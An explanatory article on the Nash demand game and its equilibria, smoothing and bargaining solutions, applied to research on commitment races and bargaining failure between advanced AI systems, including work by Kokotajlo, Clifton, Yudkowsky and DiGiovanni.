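# The Nash demand game in research on bargaining failure and commitment races among AIs

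## What is the Nash demand game, and why does it have so many equilibria?

The Nash demand game is a model of bargaining in which two players simultaneously demand shares of a prize. If the demands add up to no more than the prize, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise there is no deal, and both players get a fallback that is usually worth nothing. The game comes from John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), and economists still use it as the simplest model of two sides making take-it-or-leave-it demands.

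Researchers who study conflict between advanced AI systems, notably at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), use the game because it isolates a kind of bargaining failure they worry about. Two capable agents could end up fighting, even though there was a deal they both preferred, because each insisted on a little too much. In the demand game, this can happen without either player doing anything obviously foolish.

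### The rules, and a whole line of equilibria

Two players bargain over a prize of size 1. Player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y, each between 0 and 1. If x + y ≤ 1, each player gets what it demanded, and anything left over goes to waste. If x + y > 1, each player gets its disagreement payoff, which is 0 in the basic version.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In this game, the efficient outcomes are those in which the players receive the whole prize between them.

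Suppose player 2 is going to demand 0.3. Player 1 should then demand exactly 0.7, since a smaller demand brings in less and a larger one brings in nothing. Against a demand of 0.7, player 2 can do no better than 0.3. So the pair (0.7, 0.3) is an equilibrium. But nothing in the argument depended on the number 0.3, and it works just as well for (0.5, 0.5) or (0.99, 0.01). Every pair with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and all of them are efficient. (At the very ends the logic is weaker. A player facing a demand of 1 gets nothing whatever it does, so it has no reason to move away from 0 and no particular reason to stay there.)

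Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, point out one more equilibrium, in which both players demand everything and get nothing. Neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because any positive demand is incompatible with the other player's demand of 1, and a demand of 0 yields 0. Other pairs of incompatible demands are not equilibria. If the demands are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, player 1 would gain by dropping to 0.4.

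Bargaining failure is an outcome in which incompatible demands leave both players worse off than some available deal. The only equilibrium in definite demands that ends in failure is (1, 1), but players can still fail by making demands that are not in equilibrium, because each has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind. If player 1 expects the 0.7/0.3 split and player 2 expects an even one, they demand 0.7 and 0.5, and both get nothing. Each made the best demand given what it mistakenly believed about the other. Game theorists use the term equilibrium selection for the problem of which of several equilibria the players will settle on, and whether they will settle on the same one.

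### Randomising, and the game of Chicken

Failure can also be part of an equilibrium if the players choose at random. Let each player consider only two demands, a modest 0.4 and a greedy 0.6. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 demands 0.4 | Player 2 demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 0.4** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **Player 1 demands 0.6** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

A demand of 0.4 is safe, because it fits with either demand the other player might make. A demand of 0.6 pays off only if the other player is modest. If the other player is modest with probability p, the greedy demand is worth 0.6p on average, and a player is willing to randomise only when the two demands are worth the same:

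0.6p = 0.4, so p = 2/3.

In this equilibrium, each player demands 0.4 with probability 2/3 and 0.6 with probability 1/3. Their demands clash when both ask for 0.6, which happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Each player expects 0.4, the same as from always demanding 0.4. No other demand does better. For instance, demanding 0.5 succeeds only when the opponent demands 0.4, so its expected payoff is 0.33. Together, the players expect 0.8 of a prize worth 1. Clashes account for a little over half of the missing 0.2, and the rest goes unclaimed when both players demand 0.4.

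The table is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Demanding 0.6 corresponds to driving on and demanding 0.4 to swerving, and the worst result comes when neither player swerves. Like Chicken, the game has three equilibria: two in which one player yields to the other, and one in which both randomize. It differs slightly from textbook Chicken, where a driver who swerves would rather the other swerved too. Here a player who demands 0.4 gets 0.4 either way, because any unclaimed part of the prize is lost. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, study a variant that divides the whole prize in proportion to the demands whenever they fit. Two players who demand 0.4 then get 0.5 each, and the game matches Chicken exactly. By their formulas, when both players randomize, each demands 0.4 with probability 0.8, clashes fall to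 1 in 25, and each player expects 0.48.

The calculation for 0.4 and 0.6 works under the original rules for any modest demand a below one half, paired with the greedy demand 1 − a. Each player makes the modest demand with probability a/(1 − a) and has an expected payoff of a. Clashes become more frequent as the modest demand falls, and with 0.1 and 0.9 the players clash 79% of the time. Connell and Rasmusen also describe equilibria in which each player makes the modest demand with that same probability and otherwise draws from the whole range above it, up to 1 − a. They credit David Malueg with showing, in 2010, how large the family of equilibria is. Roughly, a random equilibrium exists for any two sets of demands, one for each player, if every demand in one set has a partner in the other that brings the total to exactly 1.

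If disagreement pays −1, as when a failed negotiation turns into a damaging fight, the greedy demand is worth 0.6p − (1 − p), where p is the probability that the other player makes the safe demand. Setting this equal to the safe demand's payoff of 0.4 gives p = 7/8. Clashes are then much rarer than when disagreement pays 0, at 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. But each player still expects only 0.4, because both demands have the same expected payoff in this equilibrium and the safe one always pays 0.4. The players gain from clashing less often, but lose as much by leaving part of the prize unclaimed more often.

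### Threats and smoothing

Nash called the game's many equilibria a "troublesome non-uniqueness" and set out to resolve it, in a passage quoted in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020).

In Nash's full model, as Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026) summarise it in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, each player first chooses a threat and then, knowing both threats, makes a demand. If the demands are compatible, the players cooperate and get what they asked for. If not, they must carry out their threats, so the threats they chose determine the disagreement payoffs. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, stress that the results mean little unless each threat is a genuine conditional commitment. That is a strong assumption about what players can do before they bargain. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash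 Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, rework the model for players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcing a threat is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off encounter.

For the second stage, Nash used a device he called smoothing. In the plain game, two demands are either compatible or not. Nash instead made the probability that they are compatible fall gradually from 1 to 0 near the limit, as if the players were slightly unsure how big the prize is. He then asked what happens to the equilibria as this range of uncertainty shrinks to nothing.

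For the simple prize the result takes only a few lines. Write s = x + y for the total demanded and P(s) for the probability that a total of s fits. Player 1's expected payoff is x · P(s). If player 1 asks for slightly more, it gains in proportion to P(s), the chance that it gets paid at all. It loses in proportion to x, the amount it now puts at greater risk, times the rate at which P is falling. At the best demand the gain and the loss balance, and the same goes for player 2:

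P(s) = x · (rate at which P falls at s)

P(s) = y · (rate at which P falls at s)

The two lines are identical except for x and y, so x = y. As the blur shrinks, the total must approach 1, because players would ask for more if it were safely below 1 and for less if it were well above. Each demand therefore approaches 1/2.

A 0.6/0.4 split does not survive because an extra 0.01 raises the smaller demand by 2.5% and the larger one by only 1.7%, while the added risk of a clash is the same. The player with less therefore has more reason to push for a larger share, while the other has more reason to give way. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) derives an even split from a related model, in which each player chooses how tough to be and being tougher always raises the risk of breakdown.

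A smoothing function that Duman and Trockel use illustrates the size of the effect. Demands that total no more than the prize always fit, and demands with a larger total s fit with probability exp(−(s − 1)²/ε), where ε sets the width of the blur. With ε = 0.01, demands that exceed the prize by a tenth still fit 37% of the time. This small amount of doubt leaves only one equilibrium instead of a whole line of them. In that equilibrium, each player demands about 0.505, and the demands fit 99% of the time.

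The taper has to be smooth, with no corners. Suppose instead that totals up to 0.95 are certain to fit and the probability of fitting then drops in a straight line to zero at 1.05. Many uneven pairs of demands, such as 0.6 and 0.35, are now equilibria, because neither player gains by moving the total away from the corner at 0.95.

In general the players bargain over utilities, the values they put on outcomes, and these need not add up to a fixed total. Let U be the set of utility pairs (u₁, u₂) that some deal can produce, and let (d₁, d₂) be the disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the pair in U that maximises the product of the gains over disagreement,

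(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), with u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂.

The Nash bargaining solution shares only its name and author with Nash equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues sketch why smoothing leads to the bargaining solution. Each player balances a slightly better deal against a slightly higher chance of no deal, and the two balancing conditions are the conditions for maximising the product of the players' gains among all demand pairs with the same probability of fitting. As the smoothing shrinks, those pairs approach the efficient deals, and any equilibrium that leaves some chance of agreement converges to the Nash bargaining solution. Reulke and colleagues report a stronger theorem by Eric van Damme that exactly one equilibrium of the demand game, the one Nash proposed, survives every smoothing in a broad class.

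With a prize of 1, the formula gives player 1 a share of (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so a threat changes the split only by changing the difference between the disagreement payoffs. Suppose player 1 can bind itself to a threat that, if carried out, would give player 1 a payoff of −0.1 and player 2 a payoff of −0.3, while player 2 has no threat of its own. Player 1's share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even though carrying out the threat would hurt both players.

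### Whose uncertainty?

In an early textbook on game theory, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa accepted that Nash's smoothing was mathematically sound but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Their doubt still seems reasonable, because the derivation above used the same function P for both players, which amounts to assuming that they share the same uncertainty about which demands fit. Everything except x and y cancelled because P was the same for both.

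Duman and Trockel drop the assumption. They apply a different power of the same taper to each player's payoff and prove that, with suitable powers, smoothing can select any efficient split that gives both players something. The powers can be read as differences in how likely the players think it is that their demands are compatible. For a 60/40 split, player 2 must put that chance at 42% when player 1 puts it at 56%. The more optimistic player gets the larger share. Duman and Trockel conclude that the even split was never more stable than the others, and that earlier authors found it because they assumed symmetric smoothing.

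Andersson and colleagues get a similar result from a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, the players know exactly how big the prize is but are slightly unsure what the other will demand. No efficient split survives every pattern of uncertainty, though each survives at least one. If both players are equally unsure, only the even split survives as the uncertainty vanishes. If one is less unsure, that player gets the bigger share. For example, when both beliefs are normal distributions and player 1's has three times the spread of player 2's, player 2 gets the whole prize in the limit.

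Smoothing is still useful where both players face the same source of uncertainty and know it equally well. A single P is then the right model, and the even split follows. But such players already agree about the odds, and getting players' beliefs to agree is a good part of the equilibrium selection problem.

### Two rules for choosing a deal

Nash had already published another defence of the Nash bargaining solution in 1950, one that does not use smoothing. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists its four axioms: the solution should be efficient, should not depend on the scale used to measure each player's utility, should treat the players alike when their positions are alike, and should not change when deals the players would not have chosen anyway become unavailable. Only the product rule satisfies all four.

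People have disputed the last axiom, and the best-known rival rule gives it up. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, treat that rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as the other canonical answer to the bargaining problem. Let b₁ be the most player 1 could get in any deal that leaves player 2 no worse off than disagreement, and define b₂ in the same way for player 2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the efficient deal at which

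(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂),

so that each player gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

For the simple prize, both rules give an even split. Suppose player 2 has no use for more than half of the prize, so that y cannot exceed 0.5. The Nash bargaining solution stays at (1/2, 1/2), because the even split is still available and still maximises the product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (2/3, 1/3), because the most player 2 could get is now half of the most player 1 could get. A player could reasonably base a demand on either rule. If player 1 uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and player 2 uses Nash, they demand 2/3 and 1/2, which add up to 7/6 of the prize, and both get nothing. If each uses the other rule instead, their demands are compatible but leave a sixth of the prize unclaimed.

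## How can the power to commit lead to breakdown between AIs?

Two players whose fairness rules lead them to make incompatible demands of 2/3 and 1/2 can still reach a deal if one of them knows the other's demand in advance. If player 2 knows that player 1 is demanding 2/3, its best demand is 1/3. If player 1 instead learns first that player 2 is demanding 1/2, its best demand is 1/2. Each player would therefore like the other to see that it cannot lower its demand. A commitment is a binding restriction on a player's own later choices, and it can influence others once they believe it.

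In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" achieves little, because the seller knows it is false. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets his price by making higher prices worse for himself, provided that the seller can see that he has made the bet and has not already made a similar one.

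Schelling then imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first gets the best available price. But if the two sides bargain by post, and the words become binding when a letter is signed, each side may sign before receiving the other's letter. Both are then committed to incompatible positions, so the sale fails.

### What happens when both sides try

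Schelling argued from examples, while Crawford built a formal model in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Dutta restates the model with slightly different payoffs in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011). Both players announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. With probability q, the loss is greater than the whole prize, so the player is stuck with its demand. Otherwise it would lose nothing. Each player then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing, and if both accept, they split equally whatever the two offers leave over.

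Suppose q is 1/4 and both players plan to demand half. Player 1 considers asking for 0.6 instead. In the second stage, each player will accept if it is free to, since sticking risks meeting an opponent who cannot retreat. Player 1 then gets:

- 0.6 if it alone is stuck (probability 3/16)
- 0.5 if player 2 alone is stuck (3/16)
- 0.55 if both are free (9/16)
- nothing if both are stuck (1/16)

The average is about 0.516, slightly more than the half it would get by not deviating, so the even split is not an equilibrium. Dutta proves that whenever q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. For any q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which breakdown happens with probability q². Only weak commitments rule out a safe agreement, because a player that can usually retreat has little to lose by trying for more.

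Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) reached a harsher result with a model in which players cannot choose whether to back down. Each attempt to commit slightly reduces the player's payoff, and the commitment holds with a fixed probability q, regardless of the demands. If commitments can fail at all, both players try to commit to the entire prize, and they end in conflict with probability q².

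To see why, let q be 0.9, and suppose the players split the prize evenly if neither ends up bound. Suppose also that player 1 tries to commit to demanding the whole prize. If player 2 stays flexible, it gets half the prize in the 10% of cases where player 1's commitment fails, for an average of 0.05. If player 2 also tries to commit to the whole prize, it has a 9% chance of being the only one bound and a 1% chance that neither is, for an average of 0.095. Player 2 should therefore try to commit as long as the attempt costs less than the difference of 0.045. Player 1 is in the same position, so both try, and they clash 81% of the time. Player 1 could have kept player 2 flexible by leaving it slightly more than 0.05 of the prize, but player 1's best demand against a flexible opponent is the whole prize. Miettinen and Perea (2010) write in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* that small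 loopholes in the other side's commitment tempt a player to bet on being the only one to succeed.

These results depend heavily on how commitments work. Dutta also studies a case in which players may face intermediate costs of backing down, and both learn those costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. In this case, asking for more also leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to hold out. Breakdown disappears if both players face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. Miettinen and Perea find that players agree immediately if commitments lapse after each round and the players take turns making offers. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) also shows immediate agreement in a repeated game in which players can concede at a cost, provided they would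 renegotiate any plan that both could improve on.

The danger therefore arises when players bind themselves before negotiating and cannot choose to back down afterwards. Whether AI makes this more common is a main question that the AI researchers below dispute or leave open.

### Commitment races

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the problem for AIs in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, which choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent does not consider how its options came about. If someone has made giving in the option with the best expected consequences, it gives in, even if they did so maliciously.

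Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards because they threaten victims who seem likely to yield and unlikely to retaliate, and they yield to credible threats themselves. Concern for reputation can restrain them, since giving in once may invite more threats. But Kokotajlo thinks the stakes are sometimes too high, or reputation too weak, for that to be enough.

An agent can therefore control much of what the others do by committing before they do. Every agent can see this, which gives each a reason to commit early, but each also has a reason to wait, because it would choose better commitments after more thought. Kokotajlo claims that the first motive pushes agents to commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. As a group, they would gain from learning more before anyone commits, but each agent gains individually by not waiting. If two of them commit without knowing about each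 other's commitments, they can lock in an outcome that is terrible for both, as when both drivers in Chicken throw out their steering wheels.

In this argument, which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other by the time it chooses, not on which commits earlier. Suppose agent A commits on Monday and agent B commits on Thursday, but B does not hear about A's commitment until Friday. A gains nothing by committing earlier, because B did not know about A's commitment when it made its own. Schelling had noticed something similar, that a bargainer who is known to be out of reach has an advantage because no message can arrive in time to deter him.

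The distinction matters more for agents that can learn about each other without exchanging messages, for example by working out what the other's program would do. Kokotajlo is especially worried about acausal bargaining, in which agents with no contact adjust their behavior to their predictions of one another. An agent in that setting may discover another's commitment by thinking for longer, and if it is a consequentialist, it will submit. Thinking longer can therefore weaken its bargaining position. One way to avoid this is to become "updateless", which roughly means following the policy that looked best before the agent learned what it now knows. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once. An agent that does it early has to make them all while it still understands little about the other agents.

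### Why AIs might be more exposed than people

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might end up in ruinous fights of this kind even if people rarely do. A person cannot simply decide to pursue a grudge for life, but an AI might be able to by altering its code. Other agents might also find an AI's commitment easier to believe. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human, so making threats would be safer for them. Reputation may also restrain them less, partly because a single threat could be so devastating and partly because they may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. Kokotajlo adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially when there is no authority above them, and that AIs ought to do better than people.

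The first of these reasons bears most directly on the economists' results, because an AI that removes its own ability to retreat is in the dangerous case. It is less clear how easily an AI could do this. An AI that binds itself by rewriting its code may be able to reverse the change, unless the change also removes its ability or wish to do so. Schelling's buyer has a related problem, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

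People do seem to hold back from committing as strongly as they could. In an experiment in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025), some participants could bind themselves in advance to reject low offers. They used this power, but less than theory predicts, and they asked for less than people who faced the same incentives while making an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer. This fits Kokotajlo's suspicion that the human record is a poor guide to agents that care only about consequences, but it isn't evidence of how AIs will behave.

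Kokotajlo also considers the objection that a capable AI would foresee the bad outcome and choose a better commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky has since made a version of this objection, which is discussed in a later section. Kokotajlo replies that the AI may have to choose before it is wise enough to see the problem, and that even AIs wiser than people may make mistakes nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many similar arguments and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

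He begins the post by describing its claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and ends it by saying he is not certain the problem is a big one. He does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, but he thinks the stakes justify far more thought about preventing them. In a note added in September 2020, he ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

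### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's most concrete example, two AIs want to avoid being bullied. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their modifications lock them into all-out war.

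Some numbers show how this could happen. Let u₁ and u₂ be the two AIs' payoffs, with (0, 0) if they disagree, and suppose that the most player 2 can get, for a given u₁, is

u₂ = min(1, 2(1 − u₁)).

Player 2 can get its maximum of 1 as long as player 1 gets no more than 1/2. Above that, every extra 0.1 for player 1 reduces the most player 2 can get by 0.2.

The Nash bargaining solution maximises u₁ × u₂. This product is u₁ up to u₁ = 1/2 and 2u₁(1 − u₁) after that. It rises over the first range and falls over the second, so the maximum is at (1/2, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most they could get. Here the most either could get is 1, so their payoffs are equal, and setting u₁ = 2(1 − u₁) gives (2/3, 2/3).

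Suppose each AI has adopted the standard that favours it, so player 1 insists on 2/3 and player 2 insists on 1. If player 1 gets 2/3, player 2 can get at most 2/3, and if player 2 gets 1, player 1 can get at most 1/2. The demands therefore cannot both be met, and if each AI also punishes the other, both end up with negative payoffs.

This is the case from the end of the previous section with player 2's payoffs doubled, which doesn't change the deal either rule chooses. Player 1 can point out that (2/3, 2/3) gives each player the same share of its best possible result. Player 2 can reply that, from there, it would gain 2% for every 1% that player 1 gave up. Neither AI is trying to exploit the other, and each has committed only to refusing what it regards as exploitation. But a policy of punishing anyone who leaves you less than 2/3 has the same effect as demanding 2/3.

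### Clifton's agenda

CLR made commitment races part of a wider research programme. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), sets out questions about how powerful AI systems might fail to cooperate. CLR posted the agenda to the Alignment Forum in December 2019 but dates it January 2020 on its own site.

Clifton expects AI to change three things that matter for bargaining: how credibly agents can commit, whether they can modify themselves or create successors, and how well they can model each other. Ordinary threats have a credibility problem because carrying one out after the target refuses usually just leaves the threatener worse off. A target who sees this has no reason to give in. Threateners can avoid this problem by making it impossible for themselves to back down. AIs that can inspect one another's code or build reliable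 commitment devices might manage this more often than people do.

AI could also make it harder to commit credibly. Clifton notes that AIs lack the signals that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger. An AI that expects to become harder to interpret might hurry to commit while others can still understand it. The power to commit also has large benefits. Enforceable contracts have helped human societies trade, and Clifton cites an experiment by Kai Quek in which people playing a war game fought much more often when commitments were not enforceable.

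Clifton leaves open whether making AIs more transparent to each other would help. A country that closely monitors its rival may notice the rival building a doomsday device and so avoid building its own at the same time. But transparency can also encourage commitment, since there is less point in throwing out your steering wheel if the other driver cannot see you do it. The effect probably depends largely on how quickly each side can verify the other's commitments. If verification is instant, the second mover can give way in time, though both still have reason to race to be first. If it is possible but slow, both sides have a reason to commit, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time to hold back.

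Clifton sketches how agents might avoid such a clash by making what the agenda calls "careful commitments". Two agents want a prize worth 1 to each. Either could commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the whole prize, or could commit to carrying it out only if the other refuses a particular split. Clifton suggests that agents might prefer the second commitment if the split gives both of them more than they would expect from the original game. Clifton takes the payoffs in the equilibrium where both randomize as a reasonable estimate of that expectation.

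Suppose, for illustration, that both agents get −1 if threats are carried out, that an agent facing a threat without making one gives up the prize, and that they share it equally if neither makes a threat. In the random equilibrium, each threatens with probability 1/3 and expects a payoff of 1/3. Any split that gives both agents more than 1/3 would be an improvement, but there are many such splits. If one agent's careful commitment reserves 0.6 for itself and the other's reserves 0.5, both pass Clifton's test, but the two shares add up to more than the whole prize, so both agents carry out their threats.

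Clifton proposes choosing among the splits with a bargaining solution such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, but acknowledges that the scheme is brittle, since it fails if the agents use different solutions or estimate each other's payoffs even slightly differently. Committing to a longer bargaining procedure, with offers and counteroffers, might be more robust. Another problem is that an agent that expects to win the race expects nearly the whole prize, so no moderate split will look like an improvement to it.

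### From Chicken to the demand game

Clifton models clashing commitments as a game of Chicken and doesn't name the Nash demand game in the agenda's main text or footnotes. Nash's 1953 paper appears there only in a list of works that assume players can credibly commit. Kokotajlo also writes about Chicken and about dividing a pie. The demand game is closely related to both. Tatur notes in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that economists often think the demand game captures the essence of bargaining in which both sides can bind themselves. Restricting each player to one modest and one greedy demand turns it into a version of Chicken, as the previous section showed. In the full game, players must also decide how much to ask for, which is what the two AIs with different standards of fairness disagree about.

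Some later work on AI does use the name. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer included a "Demand Game" in a 2022 paper on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how all parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk refers to that game in its April 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

That agenda's opening example is a demand game, though it isn't called one. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done, like Schelling's bargainers whose letters cross in the post.

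An AI could add an escape clause to such a commitment: it demands 60%, but withdraws if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. CLR argues that this may not solve the problem, because an AI known to withdraw invites the other to ask for more. If the other AI locks in 90%, the one with the escape clause is left with 10%. Each may therefore decide that it is better off without the clause.

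## Would capable AIs not simply make compatible demands?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sensible agent, unlike the AI with the escape clause, would respond to demands in a way that nobody could profit from. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, he argued that commitment races occur only between agents who act like idiots when they meet someone who seems committed.

Yudkowsky's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer demands $6 and the responder thinks $5 is fair. Yudkowsky's responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. More generally, the responder accepts any demand d above $5 with a probability just under 5/d. Committing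 earlier doesn't help the proposer, because the response depends only on the size of the demand.

The rule costs something whenever a proposer makes an unfair demand anyway. The averages below treat the acceptance probability as exactly 5/d:

| Demand | Chance of a deal | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
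| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder who always accepted the $6 demand would get $4, so Yudkowsky's responder gives up 67 cents on average to avoid rewarding that demand. If proposers know the rule and respond to it, they ask for $5 and nobody loses anything.

The deterrent is weak, though, if some responders always give in. Suppose Yudkowsky's responders accept a $6 demand 80% of the time, so that the proposer earns $4.80 on average from them. If more than one responder in six accepts every demand, a proposer who can't tell the two types apart earns more than $5 on average by demanding $6. If the other responders always refused the $6 demand, it would earn the proposer more than $5 on average only when more than five responders in six accepted everything, but a responder who refuses loses the whole $4 each time.

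### Sincere disagreement and unseen demands

The rule also assumes that the responder knows what is fair. In the previous section, player 1 insisted on a payoff of 2/3 because it used the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, while player 2 insisted on 1 because it used Nash's. Suppose they follow Yudkowsky's rule instead of going to war, and that a refusal gives both 0. If player 1 proposes (2/3, 2/3), player 2 thinks player 1 deserves only 1/2 and accepts three times in four, so each gets 1/2 on average. If player 2 proposes (1/2, 1), player 1 accepts two times in three, and the average payoffs are 1/3 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. This is far better than certain war, but two AIs acting in good faith still lose the deal a quarter or a third of the time, depending on who proposes. They can't easily make an exception for honest disagreement, since that would reward an AI for sincerely believing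 in whichever standard favoured it.

Yudkowsky has also suggested a procedure for this case, which Anthony DiGiovanni quotes and criticises in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). Each agent starts from the outcome it thinks fair and lists fallbacks that are steadily worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). Unless their ideas of fairness are very far apart, the two lists meet at a deal that wastes a little value but is better than fighting. Neither agent gains by starting from a greedier standard.

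DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, accepts that this works once both AIs have agreed to it. But an AI that is confident the other will back down may not agree, because agreeing would assure the other that the worst kind of conflict won't happen, and the other might then ask for more. The other AI could promise not to ask for more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first had not agreed.

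A further difficulty in the demand game is that neither player sees the other's demand before choosing their own. If one commits to 0.5 and the other to 0.6, they are certain to clash. An agent could commit to Yudkowsky's refusal rule instead of a fixed amount, but the rule only deters agents who expect it when they choose their demands. DiGiovanni thinks the proposal falls short here, because an agent that insists on fairness does so regardless of what the other has chosen, since otherwise others could exploit it. It therefore shouldn't be very confident that the other agent will adjust to its policy.

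The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar predicament in 1984. On his imaginary island, one person enslaves another by threatening to blow them both up. The victim escapes slavery by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Later the bully forgets about the change and makes the threat again over a coconut, the victim ignores it, and both die. Parfit concluded that becoming a threat-ignorer had been rational but that ignoring this particular threat was not. Yudkowsky would presumably say that ignoring it was rational too, but on either view the policy is worthwhile only if it usually prevents the threat.

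### How sensible will the AIs be?

Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about ideally rational agents. His own argument was about consequentialists in a narrow sense, which excludes an agent that sometimes turns down $4 and gets nothing. He worried that the first powerful AIs might be consequentialists of this kind. Experts who are asked for a theory of rationality usually give one in which agents make the best response to whatever others have done. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or the AI might absorb it early from its surroundings. It might also learn to reason this way because doing so works well when no other agents are involved, and it might already be in a commitment race by the time it could change itself.

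Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and couldn't see how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and had been describing properties a solution would need. His rule for the ultimatum game starts from a fair share of $5, but bargainers who disagree about what is fair have no agreed number to start from.

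Another commenter pointed out that the other player can use the same trick, by checking which standard of fairness an agent uses and punishing it more the further that standard is from its own. An agent that responded to this incentive would adopt the other player's standard. Yudkowsky answered that smart agents would not play in a way that rewards whoever reasons one level higher, and that one should refuse to yield to an opponent who tried it. The commenter replied that refusing also hurts the one who refuses, and asked why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's attitude. A superintelligence that initially believed others would simulate it and then give in might prefer to be stubborn.

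Yudkowsky also drew an analogy with the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. He had long suspected that two perfectly rational agents could find a way out of it, and thought people should have the same suspicion about commitment races. DiGiovanni replies that players in the prisoner's dilemma can agree on the outcome they want and need only a reliable way to reach it, but bargainers want different efficient outcomes. Even with better technology for keeping agreements, bargainers would still have to settle which agreement to make.

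A later post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), disputes the idea of a race more directly. It argues that agents are under little time pressure, because each can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before reading the other's commitment. Both sides would then choose moderate demands, with penalties that grow with the overlap between the demands.

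In the post's example, each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's losses lead it to destroy more of the other's share, until both have 47%. The losses are small because the demands overlap by only two points. If both demand D percent, the same rule leaves each with 200 − 3D percent, so two AIs that each lock in 60%, as in CLR's example, end up with 20% apiece, and two that each demand two-thirds end up with nothing. The scheme depends on the two sides guessing each other's demands quite accurately, and the post simply expects superintelligences to do that.

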